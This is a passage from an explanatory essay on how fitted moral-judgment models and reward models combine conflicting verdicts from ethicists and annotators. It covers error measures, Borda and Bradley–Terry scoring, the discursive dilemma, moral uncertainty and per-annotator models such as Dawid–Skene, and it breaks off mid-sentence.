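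The largest net change in this group was on the trolley problem, where the lead of "switch" over "don't switch" shrank by about 12 percentage points. Relative to the average for the three ethical theories, virtue ethics gained 4.4 points and consequentialism lost 4.0, which were also among the largest changes. The surveys were eleven years apart, so these people may have had good reasons to change their minds.

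Repeating a question within days is a better way to measure slips and passing moods. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler et al., 2024) asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult. The participants were lay people, so these figures may not apply to ethicists. The order experiments give some reason to doubt that ethicists would be much steadier, but they tested a different kind of instability.

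Instability lowers the agreement ceiling further. Suppose the ten judges in the seven-to-three case each depart from their usual verdict one time in ten. The majority verdict then appears in only 66% of the labels on average:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Asking each judge three times and taking that judge's majority answer raises the figure to 69%, provided the slips are independent. Further repetition brings it closer to 70% but never higher, because the other three judges really hold a different view. None of the fitted models described so far came with repeated verdicts from its ethicists.

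### Agreeing for different reasons

Judges who agree on a verdict may disagree on the reasons for it. In the PhilPapers Survey, at least 719 of the 1,785 philosophers would switch the trolley but did not say they would push the man, while some others would do both. This minimum is the number who chose "switch" minus the number who chose "push".

A consequentialist who counts only lives saved has the same reason to act in both cases. A philosopher who accepts the doctrine of double effect distinguishes them, because the doctrine holds that it is worse to use a person's death as a means of saving others than to cause a death as a side effect. The man on the side track dies as a side effect, but the man on the bridge is the means of stopping the trolley. The two philosophers therefore give the same label in the first case and opposite labels in the second.

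If the training set contained only cases like the first, a model could match both philosophers perfectly without any evidence about how much it matters to use someone as a means. The data would not determine that weight, just as they would not determine the weight on refusal in the treatment example if no patient had refused. The footbridge case would determine it, but the two philosophers label that case differently.

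This is a serious problem for Anderson and Anderson's policy of training only on cases where ethicists agree. Ethicists with different moral reasons will disagree on exactly the cases where those reasons lead to different verdicts. Excluding these cases can make it impossible to learn from the remaining ones why the ethicists reached their verdicts.

Ethicists can also accept the same principles and disagree about a case. Two followers of Ross may accept the same list of duties but disagree about whether to break a promise, because they weigh the duties differently. A designer who asked these two only which principles they accept would find complete agreement.

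Researchers can ask ethicists for their reasons, but the answers may not be stable either. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order, and 46% did after seeing them in the other order. This suggests that some of them chose a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given. The effect did not replicate in the later experiment, where the figures were 59% and 62%. In that experiment, however, philosophers' views on whether it is worse to harm someone face to face depended on whether they had seen the push or the trapdoor.

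An ethicist's stated reasons are still worth collecting, but they should not be treated as a record of how she reached her verdict. A better way to test whether a reason affected the verdict is to change one feature of the case and ask again. If she says the man's death matters because he is used as a means, her verdict should change when his death becomes a side effect and everything else stays the same.

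### The dispute over moral expertise

This leaves open why anyone should fit a model to ethicists' verdicts instead of other people's. In a well-known 1972 defence of moral expertise, Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers' training in argument makes them more likely to notice a bad inference. They also know the main moral theories and the objections to them, and they can spend their working lives thinking about moral problems, while most people have to fit such thinking around other things.

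Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. An ethicist considering the same patients in an office the next day would clearly have an advantage, because they would have more time to think. Hospital ethics committees have less of an advantage than one might expect. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that members rarely have time to review all the information carefully, may listen to some colleagues more than others, and are at risk of groupthink.

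Some evidence also suggests that philosophers reason well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2010 study in which philosophers did better than others on simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers. But this skill did not protect them from order effects. Tobia and colleagues argue that anyone defending philosophers' moral intuitions must show that they differ from other people's and that they are less likely to depend on irrelevant factors. The order experiments count against the second claim.

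The philosopher Sarah McGrath raises a difficulty that would remain even if ethicists' judgments were perfectly steady. People who know nothing about meteorology can test a forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains, but nobody can test a moral expert this way. To decide whether the expert's past verdicts were right, people have to make moral judgments of their own, so they will tend to recognise expertise in those who already agree with them. People who build moral models face the same problem when they choose a panel of ethicists.

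One reply is that some checks on ethicists' judgments don't require knowing which judgments are correct. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that most people think moral judgments should not rest on ignorance, confusion or bias, and criticise others whose judgments do. If an ethicist's verdict changes with the order of the cases, she has failed by a standard she probably accepts. But passing such a test does little to show that her judgments are sound. Someone who opposed every treatment for every patient would also be consistent, and no one should train a medical adviser on his judgments.

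Another reply is to test would-be experts on cases that almost everyone agrees about. We can tell without a theory that someone who approves of torturing people for fun is not a moral expert. Such cases can help us exclude terrible judges, but not choose between two sensible ones who disagree about a teenager's refusal of chemotherapy. McGrath's objection is strongest for contested labels, where a model's designers would most like to rely on an expert.

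Some studies look at how ethicists behave instead. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments on eight issues, including voting, organ donation and answering students' emails. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some issues, such as vegetarianism and giving to charity, but did not behave significantly better on any of them. This is weak evidence against their judgment, because people can be right about what they should do and still not do it.

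A more modest form of deference avoids part of the problem. Ethicists could be good at noticing relevant considerations and explaining the arguments for each, without being especially good at weighing them. Other people can assess an argument once they hear it, which they cannot do in the same way with a bare verdict. On this view, ethicists should help choose a model's features and check its structure, but there is less reason to let them alone determine the weights. The experiments fit this division reasonably well, since they found instability in philosophers' verdicts and not in their knowledge of moral arguments.

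### When experts and their community disagree

Even a panel that agrees on everything may not represent the people its model would affect. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that expert committees often have different values from the local community. They accept that the experts are sometimes right and the public wrong, but they think the public's values should still count, because the public may have noticed a valid concern that the experts missed and because it pays for public hospitals. A hospital that ignores its community's values may also lose the community's support.

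They use kidney transplants as their example. In the United States, about 100,000 people are waiting for a kidney, so doctors and hospitals often have to choose between patients. Most kidney exchanges consider medical compatibility, age, health, the quality of the organ and time on the waiting list. Many people in the surveys by Sinnott-Armstrong, Skorburg and their colleagues would also consider how many dependents a patient has, whether the patient has a record of violent crime, and whether misbehaviour caused the kidney disease.

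Suppose ten transplant experts all agree that a criminal record is irrelevant. Their agreement ceiling is 100%, and a model that ignores criminal records could reach it. Many members of the public would still reject some of that model's verdicts. Measuring agreement within the panel could not reveal this, because the people who would object are not on it.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose using surveys and experiments to find out which features people consider morally relevant. Machine learning would then predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial, so the method does more than replace the experts with an opinion poll. For example, it would correct a judgment based on a misunderstanding about dialysis without imposing values that the person rejects.

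Correcting people's judgments for factual mistakes is straightforward, but correcting them for bias is much harder. One person may give a patient who committed a violent crime lower priority for an organ because he thinks scarce organs should go to people who have respected others' lives. Another may call this prejudice and want to remove that judgment from the data. To predict what an impartial person would say, the designers have to decide whether caring about the patient's past is partiality or a moral reason, and a survey of what people currently think cannot settle that question.

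## What mathematics says about fitting one model to conflicting verdicts

After a team has chosen its panel and collected the verdicts, it still has to fit one model to them. Someone picks a formula for measuring error, often the software's default, and the program searches for the weights with the least error. When the judges disagree, this seemingly technical choice of formula can determine which verdict the model gives.

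### Mean, median and majority

Suppose three ethicists rate an intervention on METHAD's scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for). Two give it 0.4 and the third gives it 1.0. The model must return a single number s, and any s of 0.5 or more counts as approval.

Squared error adds up the squared distances between s and the three labels:

(s − 0.4)² + (s − 0.4)² + (s − 1)²

This sum is smallest where its slope, 2(s − 0.4) + 2(s − 0.4) + 2(s − 1), is zero. That happens when 3s = 1.8, so the best value of s is the mean, 0.6, which counts as approval.

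Absolute error adds up the distances without squaring them. Moving s slightly to the right increases its distance to every label on its left and reduces its distance to every label on its right by the same amount. Below 0.4, all three labels are on the right, so moving right reduces the error. Between 0.4 and 1, two labels are on the left and only one is on the right, so moving right increases it. The error is therefore smallest at the median, 0.4, and the model rejects.

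A team could also convert the labels to yes or no first, which gives no, no and yes, and then count mismatches. Answering "no" produces one mismatch and answering "yes" produces two, so the model gives the majority's answer, "no".

The distances can be raised to any power p of at least 1, with p = 1 giving plain distances and p = 2 giving squares. In this example the output passes 0.5 when p is about 1.43. With the same labels from the same three ethicists, a program using p = 1.4 would advise against the intervention and one using p = 1.5 would advise in favour.

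Neither measure is always more cautious. If the ratings were 0.6, 0.6 and 0, the mean would be 0.4 and the median 0.6, so a model fitted with squared error would now reject and one fitted with absolute error would approve. Under squared error, one strong opinion can outweigh two mild ones, whereas under absolute error the strength of the opinions mostly doesn't matter. Whoever chooses the error measure is therefore deciding a moral question, namely whether a minority's strong conviction should prevail over a lukewarm majority.

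Forecasters face the same problem. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), squared error is the most popular measure in academic work on forecasts. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) argues that people who set forecasting tasks should state the error measure or ask for a specific summary, such as the mean, because a forecaster judged by absolute error should report a different number from one judged by squared error. Similarly, a moral adviser's output of 0.6 is hard to interpret unless the user knows which summary of the panel's verdicts it estimates.

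The conflict disappears if all the labels are yes or no and the model can fit each case separately. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the mean label for a case is the share of judges who approve, which exceeds 0.5 exactly when most of them approve. The median label is the majority verdict.

### Choosing an error measure without an answer key

*Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) studies how to learn one function from the judgments of conference reviewers who disagree. Each reviewer scores papers on criteria such as novelty and technical quality, then gives an overall recommendation, but reviewers weigh the criteria differently. The function maps criteria scores to a recommendation, much as a moral model turns features into a verdict. In most of machine learning, researchers can compare error measures by checking which one leads to better predictions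 of the truth. They can't do that here, because no one has a list of the papers that truly deserved acceptance.

They considered a family of error measures with two exponents. One determines how to combine a single reviewer's errors across papers, and the other how to combine the totals of different reviewers. Instead of testing these measures against an answer key, they listed three properties that a fair method should have:

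- If all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the method returns that recommendation.
- If one paper's recommendations, sorted from lowest to highest, are all at least as high as another's, its final score is at least as high too.
- No reviewer can bring the result closer to her own opinion by misreporting it.

They proved that only absolute error, with both exponents equal to 1, has all three properties. The example with the three ethicists shows how squared error lacks the third. Suppose the enthusiastic ethicist's honest rating is 0.7. The mean would be 0.5, but she can raise it to 0.6, which is closer to what she believes, by reporting 1.0. The median is 0.4 either way.

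This seems to favor the median, but Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) show a drawback in *No Agreement Without Loss*. Under the median, a paper with recommendations of 8, 8, 3 and 8 and another with 8, 8, 9 and 8 both get a final score of 8, although the second is clearly better liked. The researchers propose a stricter property, consistency, which requires one paper to score higher than another if its sorted recommendations are all at least as high and at least one is higher. Squared error has this property, but they prove that no continuous method that respects unanimous recommendations can be both consistent and safe from misreporting. A team has to decide which matters more. Ethicists on a small research panel may have little reason to exaggerate, but this could change if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat.

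Both proofs assume that all reviewers give a paper the same criteria scores and disagree only about the overall recommendation. Barceló and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and show that without it, a reviewer can sometimes change the result a lot by misreporting her opinion very slightly. The corresponding assumption about ethicists is that they all read the facts of a case the same way.

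### A majority view that no weights can express

Yes/no labels avoid the conflict between the mean and the median, but fitting one set of weights to many cases creates a new problem. Suppose each case has four yes/no features: the patient wants the treatment, the patient understands it, it will probably work, and it carries little risk. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, 1100 describes a patient who wants and understands a risky treatment that will probably fail.

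Ethicist 1 approves a treatment whenever the patient wants and understands it. Ethicist 2 approves whenever the treatment will probably work and carries little risk. Ethicist 3 always approves. Additive weights can express each of these views. For ethicist 1, wanting the treatment and understanding it each have weight 1, the other two features have weight 0, and she approves if the total is at least 2. For ethicist 2, likely success and low risk have weight 1 instead, with the same threshold. For ethicist 3, all the weights and the threshold are 0.

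| Case | Ethicist 1 | Ethicist 2 | Ethicist 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | approve | reject | approve | approve |
| 0011 | reject | approve | approve | approve |
| 1010 | reject | reject | approve | reject |
| 0101 | reject | reject | approve | reject |

No single set of weights can reproduce the last column. Call the weights w₁ to w₄ and the threshold t. To approve the first two cases, the model needs

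w₁ + w₂ ≥ t and w₃ + w₄ ≥ t

so all four weights together must be at least 2t. To reject the other two, it needs

w₁ + w₃ < t and w₂ + w₄ < t

so all four weights together must be less than 2t. They cannot be both. The proof works because each pair of cases contains every feature exactly once. It doesn't depend on the algorithm or the amount of data.

An additive model can still fit the majority's verdicts closely. With weights (2,2,1,1) and a threshold of 4, it matches the majority in 15 of the 16 possible cases, or 94%. Its only error is 0011, where it rejects a safe and effective treatment for a patient who neither wants nor understands it. With weights (1,1,2,2) and the same threshold, it also matches 15 cases and fails only on 1100. A search for the best additive model will therefore get either ethicist 1's characteristic case or ethicist 2's wrong, and chance may determine which.

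Averaging the ethicists' own weights doesn't help either. With the numbers above, the average model gives each feature a weight of 1/3 and has a threshold of 4/3, so it approves only the case with all four features, while the majority approves seven of the 16 cases. Ethicist 3 approves every case whether her threshold is 0 or −10, so her verdicts give no reason to prefer either number. But using −10 lowers the average threshold to −2, and the average model then approves every case.

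A more flexible model can reproduce the majority's verdicts. A two-clause rule like those MedEthEx learns, "approve if both of the first two features are present or both of the last two are", fits all 16 cases. However, none of the three ethicists holds this view. A researcher who saw only the majority labels might conclude that ethicists use a rule in which considerations interact, when each of them just adds up weights. Before interpreting such a rule as moral structure, a researcher should check whether it also fits each ethicist's verdicts.

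### The discursive dilemma

Philosophers and legal theorists found a similar problem in groups that vote on several connected questions. Suppose three ethicists all accept the same principle, that doctors should give a treatment if and only if the patient understands it and it will probably work. They disagree only about the facts:

| | Patient understands | Will probably work | Treat |
|---|---|---|---|
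| Ethicist A | yes | yes | yes |
| Ethicist B | yes | no | no |
| Ethicist C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each ethicist is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the principle that all three accept. This problem, called the discursive dilemma, also affects procedures other than majority voting. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always produce consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments, gives all judges equal influence and treats every question in the same way.

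The majority's view in the example with weights is consistent, since a two-clause rule can express it. But in both problems, every individual judge has a property that the majority lacks. In one the property is logical consistency, and in the other it is additive weights.

The dilemma is a practical danger when building a training set. If a team has the panel vote on each feature and then on the verdict, the case above enters the data as a patient who understands an effective treatment, labelled "do not treat". None of the ethicists would give such a patient that label, so a disagreement about facts has removed their shared moral principle from the data.

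The remedy is to store each ethicist's verdict with her own reading of the case. The table then becomes three training examples (yes, yes, treat; yes, no, do not treat; no, yes, do not treat), and the shared principle fits all of them. This is a good reason not to merge the votes too early or have one person score the features for the whole panel.

### Scores from comparisons

Many systems learn from comparisons instead of ratings. Judges see two options and choose the better one, which is also how developers usually collect the data for reward models. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score u and assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is

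P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. If one option's score is higher by 1, it wins 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

The formula treats a 60–40 split as evidence that A is slightly better and that people sometimes make the wrong choice. But the same split could come from 60% of judges who always prefer A and 40% who always prefer B. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what the model learns from such a population. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judges' choices but is not an input to the model, such as a judge's identity.

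They proved that the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins against the others. The name comes from an old voting rule in which each voter's ranking gives an option one point for every option below it. The theorem has four conditions:

- The program has unlimited data.
- It draws the pairs for comparison uniformly at random.
- Each option can receive any score, regardless of the scores of similar options.
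- The fit includes a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which guarantees a single best solution.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for the version without the penalty, assuming that a best fit with finite scores exists. As with squared error, the slope must be zero at the best fit, which means that the model's predicted average win rate for each option equals that option's average win rate in the data. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores must follow the order of the real averages, which are the Borda counts.

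### The majority's choice can lose

Suppose three judges rank three options A > B > C and the other two rank them B > C > A. A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so A wins every majority vote. The Borda points are different:

| | From the three judges | From the two judges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

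B wins by 7 to 6, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these judges puts B first. Working out the scores without the penalty shows how far the model departs from individual comparisons:

| Comparison | Share of judges | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets every option's average win rate right (60% for A and 70% for B), but predicts that B will usually beat A.

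This is not obviously a mistake, since two of the five judges put A last and nobody puts B last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda favours broadly acceptable options over ones that a narrow majority supports, and critics complain that it therefore rewards bland compromises. People who think a majority should always get its way will object to B, while those who care more about avoiding strong opposition may prefer it. The fitting procedure puts avoiding strong opposition ahead of majority rule, usually without anyone on the team having discussed the choice.

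A third option, C, also decides the outcome, even though nobody ranks it first. The model would have put A first if the team had compared only A with B, or if C had made up less than a fifth of the options drawn for comparison. How often an option appears thus acts as a hidden moral weight, like the number of refusals in METHAD's training set. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem with language models, which can produce many near-copies of one answer. Adding these copies can change the scores of the other answers. Giving less weight to answers that resemble many others helps, but someone then has to define how similar two answers must be.

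Judges can also gain by lying. If the three who prefer A reported A > C > B, A would win with 6 points, ahead of C with 5 and B with 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have a similar incentive when their answers train a language model.

A small change to the data reverses the result again. Halpern and colleagues note that many teams replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The model then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins two contests and B one, so A comes first. Cleaning the labels this way changes the voting rule, though it may look like removing noise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions.

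Majority votes between pairs of options don't always produce an overall winner. If three judges rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so any single ranking must contradict the majority on at least one pair.

### What comparisons leave out

A comparison doesn't show how much better the chosen option is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eight students in ten lose 1 point of benefit by reading about the grant and the other two gain 50. Mentioning the grant adds 92 points in total but loses the comparison by eight votes to two. A model trained on comparisons learns to leave the grant out, while one trained by squared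 error on honest ratings would learn to include it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But they also prove that the fitted scores follow the order of the averages if the hidden differences between judges shift each option's value by a random amount, drawn independently from the same distribution, and that distribution meets a mild condition. So the distinction between random noise and factions matters here, as it did in the simulations by Alcaraz and colleagues.

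Collecting data differently can recover some information. With one comparison per person, a population that doesn't care which option wins looks the same as one split evenly between passionate supporters of each. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can distinguish such populations, under certain assumptions about how people form their preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose as an additional signal. Models that describe each judge separately, such as Dawid–Skene and hierarchical models, can be fitted only if the dataset records who gave each label.

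### Overruling everyone

The Borda theorem assumes that each option can have any score, but a model that judges new options must calculate scores from their features. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and others showing that, with this restriction, a model that adds up weighted features can rank one option above another even though every judge ranks them the other way round, which is worse than favouring the wrong side of a disagreement. The theorem covers a broad class of error measures, including the one used to fit Bradley–Terry models.

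An invented example shows how this can happen. Judges compare four chatbot answers, scored for formality and accuracy as (0,0), (0,0.01), (1,0) and (2,1). Sixty percent of the judges like formality and 40% dislike it just as strongly. All of them like accuracy a little, so they unanimously prefer (0,0.01) to (0,0). In every other pair, the more formal answer wins by 60 to 40.

The best Bradley–Terry fit with additive weights gives formality a weight of about 0.29 and accuracy a weight of about −0.07. The answer (2,1) is twice as formal as (1,0), so the formality weight alone would predict that it beats the informal answers by a bigger margin, but the same 60% vote for it each time. The model can fit the smaller margin only by giving accuracy a negative weight. The one unanimous comparison could correct this, but its two answers differ so little that it has almost no influence.

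When two answers are equally formal, this model scores the less accurate one higher, and every judge would disagree. Accuracy is the one thing the judges all value, but it has a negative weight because they disagree about formality. So a negative weight in a fitted moral model does not show that anyone on the panel counts that consideration against an action.

### Giving moral theories probabilities

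The calculations so far combine the verdicts of people. Another approach combines moral theories. Someone who is unsure whether utilitarianism or a theory of rights is correct can assign each a probability and choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

expected choiceworthiness = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

Each p is the probability that a theory is correct, and each s is how choiceworthy the option is according to that theory. The formula works like the expected value of a bet, with moral theories in place of outcomes. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this approach in their book *Moral Uncertainty*.

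Moral theories are hard to combine because they score options in different units. Suppose a doctor gives 60% probability to a theory of rights and 40% to a theory that counts years of life, and a competent patient refuses a drug that would give her ten more years.

| Option | Theory of rights | Years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Accept her refusal | 1 | 0 |
| Treat her openly against her will | 0 | 10 |
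| Hide the drug in her food | −5 | 10 |

Between the first two options, accepting her refusal scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and treating her scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the doctor should treat. But if the second theory's scores were in decades instead of years, treating would score only 0.4 and the doctor should accept the refusal. Neither theory includes a rate for converting between violated rights and years of life.

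Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, use a solution that Bogosian proposed for machines. They divide each theory's scores by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out those scores are. For theories that only rank the options, they first calculate a version of the Borda score, which is the number of options ranked below an option minus the number ranked above it.

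Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same result in years as in decades, and with two options the doctor should accept the refusal, by 1.2 to 0.8. But the result now depends on which other options are on the list. Hiding the drug scores so low under the theory of rights that including it raises that theory's standard deviation, which shrinks the gap between accepting the refusal and openly overriding it. With all three options, treating openly scores about 0.85, accepting the refusal 0.23 and hiding the drug −0.29, so adding an option that comes last changes the recommendation to treating the patient against her will.

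Bogosian wanted to calculate the standard deviation over a representative set of options so that the scale would not depend on the choice at hand. Takeshita and colleagues found such a set hard to select and used only the options being compared. Selecting a representative set would also require judging which moral situations are typical.

Takeshita and colleagues built their system from three language models, trained on examples labelled for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Combined, the models matched 82.3% of the labels on short, everyday moral items, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for each model alone. But Takeshita and colleagues say the items don't cover controversial topics, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles contested labels. The crowd workers who labelled the training examples also didn't apply the theories strictly. Three doctoral students in philosophy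 thought the system would not help an expert in ethics, because it gives no reasons for its verdicts.

Takeshita and colleagues gave the three theories equal weight in this experiment, and justified this with the PhilPapers Survey, in which roughly equal shares of philosophers endorsed them. But the survey measures only endorsement, so this justification assumes that the share of philosophers who hold a theory approximates the probability that it is true.

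Taking the mean also assumes that the ethicists use the scale in the same way, because averaging the ratings 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 is the same calculation as expected choiceworthiness with a probability of one third for each ethicist's view. If one ethicist reserves 1.0 for emergencies and another gives it to any treatment she would recommend, the average of their ratings means very little.

### Combining considerations and combining people

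*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) separates two tasks that fitted models tend to mix. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on an option, such as harm, benefit and autonomy. Social aggregation combines the judgments or preferences of different people. Someone deciding alone still has to weigh the considerations, and a panel still has to combine its members' judgments even after each member has weighed them.

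One example of moral aggregation is a platform's decision about whether to censor a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Protecting the child's dignity favours removing it, while its historical importance and its place in the public domain favour leaving it up. Counting considerations favours leaving it up, two to one. A different rule, which scores each option by the one consideration it treats as decisive, can give both options the same negative score. These two rules for combining considerations can disagree even when only one person is deciding.

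A moral value model fitted to a panel combines considerations through its weights, and combines people through the error measure used to set those weights. A moderate weight on refusals may mean that every ethicist gives refusals moderate importance, or that half consider them decisive and half disregard them. It is impossible to tell which from the fitted weight alone, but fitting a separate model to each ethicist first could show the difference, if each has judged enough cases.

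Baum and Slavkovik use the distinction to argue that developers can't avoid a moral choice by asking people what they want and combining the answers, a common hope in AI alignment because philosophers can't agree on a moral theory. Someone still has to decide whose judgments count, how to record them and which rule combines them. The examples above support their argument, since switching between squared and absolute error, or between Borda and Copeland, can reverse a verdict even when nobody's judgments change.

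They also argue that some decisions should not be made collectively at all. They call this condition liberalism, following the economist Amartya Sen. Their example is a phone that blocks nude images because its owner objects to them, where a vote among all users would be irrelevant. A competent patient's refusal of treatment is a stronger example. If the decision belongs to the patient, a panel's average opinion about whether she should accept the treatment has no authority over her.

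### Why aggregate at all

These results don't show that combining conflicting verdicts is pointless. A hospital has to decide whether to treat a patient, and it can't wait for moral philosophers to agree. Without a formal rule, it will combine opinions informally, perhaps by following whoever speaks most confidently in the committee meeting. An informal procedure can also favour a strong minority or a narrow majority, and this is harder to notice than when a formal rule does so.

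People can inspect an explicit rule. If a patient's family asks why one strong approval outweighed two mild objections, the hospital can point to the squared error and either defend it or replace it. Baum and Slavkovik accept social aggregation on similar terms. They think that, without agreement on moral principles, the best available procedure makes its assumptions explicit and remains open to scrutiny and revision. The impossibility theorems help with that scrutiny by showing which attractive properties cannot be combined, so that a team knows which ones it must choose between.

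Choosing the properties is itself a moral decision, and ethicists may disagree about that too. But people who disagree about a teenager's chemotherapy may still agree that a method should respect unanimous verdicts, or that nobody should gain by exaggerating. People often find it easier to agree on a procedure than on its results. That agreement can break down once they see which procedure favours their side, so a panel should choose its rule before it sees the fitted model.

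Inspection also requires keeping each ethicist's original rating, not just the average. Anyone with those ratings can refit the model using squared error, absolute error and a majority vote, and list the cases where the verdict changes. A team could publish that list with the model and send those cases to a person instead of returning a confident number.

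## Experiments that model each annotator separately

A team that keeps each ethicist's labels separate can estimate, for example, how often each one errs, which weights she uses or which other judges she resembles. Several research groups have built such models, using labels from trained coders, crowd workers, website visitors and train passengers. None used a panel of ethicists, but the methods would carry over to one. The methods rest on different assumptions about what a disagreement is.

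### One true answer and a set of error rates

The Dawid–Skene model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1979, assumes that every case has one true label and that each judge reports it with her own error rates. Nobody knows the true labels or the error rates, so a program estimates them in turn:

1. It takes the majority verdict in each case as a first guess at the true label.
2. It counts how often each judge departs from these guesses, separately for cases whose true label seems to be "treat" and "do not treat".
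3. It uses the error rates to recalculate how probable each label is, so that judges who seem reliable count for more.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The calculation in the third step is

P(true label is k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ × …

Here πₖ is how common label k is, and each θ is the probability that a particular judge would give the verdict she gave if k were the true label. The model handles careless mistakes well. If someone clicks at random, it soon estimates high error rates for her and her verdicts lose their influence, whereas a majority vote would count them like everyone else's.

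It works badly for a consistent minority. Suppose five ethicists judge the eight treatment cases from the first worked example. Three have the first ethicist's weights, (2,5), and two have the second ethicist's, (1,1).

| Cases (benefit, refusal) | Ethicists A, B and C | Ethicists D and E |
|---|---|---|
| (3,1), (1,0), (4,1) | treat | treat |
| (2,2), (1,1) | do not | do not |
| (4,2), (3,2), (5,3) | do not | treat |

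The majority says "do not" in five cases, and D and E say "treat" in three of those five. The program therefore gives them an error rate of 60% on patients who should not be treated, while A, B and C appear to make no errors. To avoid rates of exactly zero, suppose it adds one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong one to each count, and smooths the share of "treat" labels in the same way. The two possible labels for (4,2) then compare as follows:

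treat: 0.4 × 0.2³ × 0.8² ≈ 0.002

do not: 0.6 × 0.857³ × 0.571² ≈ 0.123

The program assigns a probability of about 98% to "do not" being the true label, although the panel split three to two, and further rounds barely change this. If C changed sides, the program would assign about 97% to "treat" and estimate that A and B wrongly refuse treatment to half the patients who need it. D and E follow their rule consistently, but the model cannot represent a second defensible rule.

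### Coders who "miss" moral content

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, fitted a variant of this model to three collections of texts: tweets labelled by 23 trained coders, Reddit comments labelled by six trained coders, and passages from news articles labelled by 654 crowd workers. The annotators had marked which of five moral concerns each text expresses: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). These concerns come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of morality. Identifying the moral concerns in a text is a different task from judging what someone should do.

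Skorski and Landowska then added a language model as one more annotator and estimated its error rates in the same way. They did this separately for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. Judged against the inferred true labels, humans on average missed a concern in 52.7% of the texts that expressed it, compared with 19.4% for the language models. The language models wrongly marked a concern somewhat more often than humans did, at 16.1% compared with 10.1%. Skorski and Landowska conclude that people systematically overlook moral content.

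The conclusion assumes that each text has one true label. If one coder marks "care" only when a text states it openly and another also marks hints of it, they will disagree repeatedly, and the model has to treat one of them as mistaken. Different thresholds seem a more likely explanation than inattention when trained coders "miss" more than half of what they were trained to find.

Skorski and Landowska did seek outside evidence by having an independent expert review selected posts in which the language models had found much more moral content than the coders. The expert agreed with the models on most of them. But this is one person's reading of posts chosen because the two sides disagreed. In one post, someone asks whether Macron should get rid of the Algerian dictator. None of the coders marked any moral concern, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority, and a careful reader could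 defend either answer.

Training annotators can also remove disagreement before any model is fitted. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), coders attended lectures, practised and discussed their differences. The team then kept the top five, chosen partly for how well they agreed with others. The paper warns that maximising agreement can suppress natural variation in moral sentiment. In Skorski and Landowska's data, a kappa-like measure of agreement on the five concerns runs from 0.64 to 0.83 for the Reddit coders and from 0.33 to 0.44 for the crowd workers. The two groups also labelled different texts, so these figures don't show how much of the agreement came from training and selection.

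### Weights drawn around a group average

A hierarchical model gives each judge her own weights, which vary around an average for her group, and estimates the individual weights and the group average together. It does not assume a true answer. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) develops such a model to explain how children could work out the values of the people around them from a few examples.

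In their model, a person i acts on a mixture of her own welfare and other people's:

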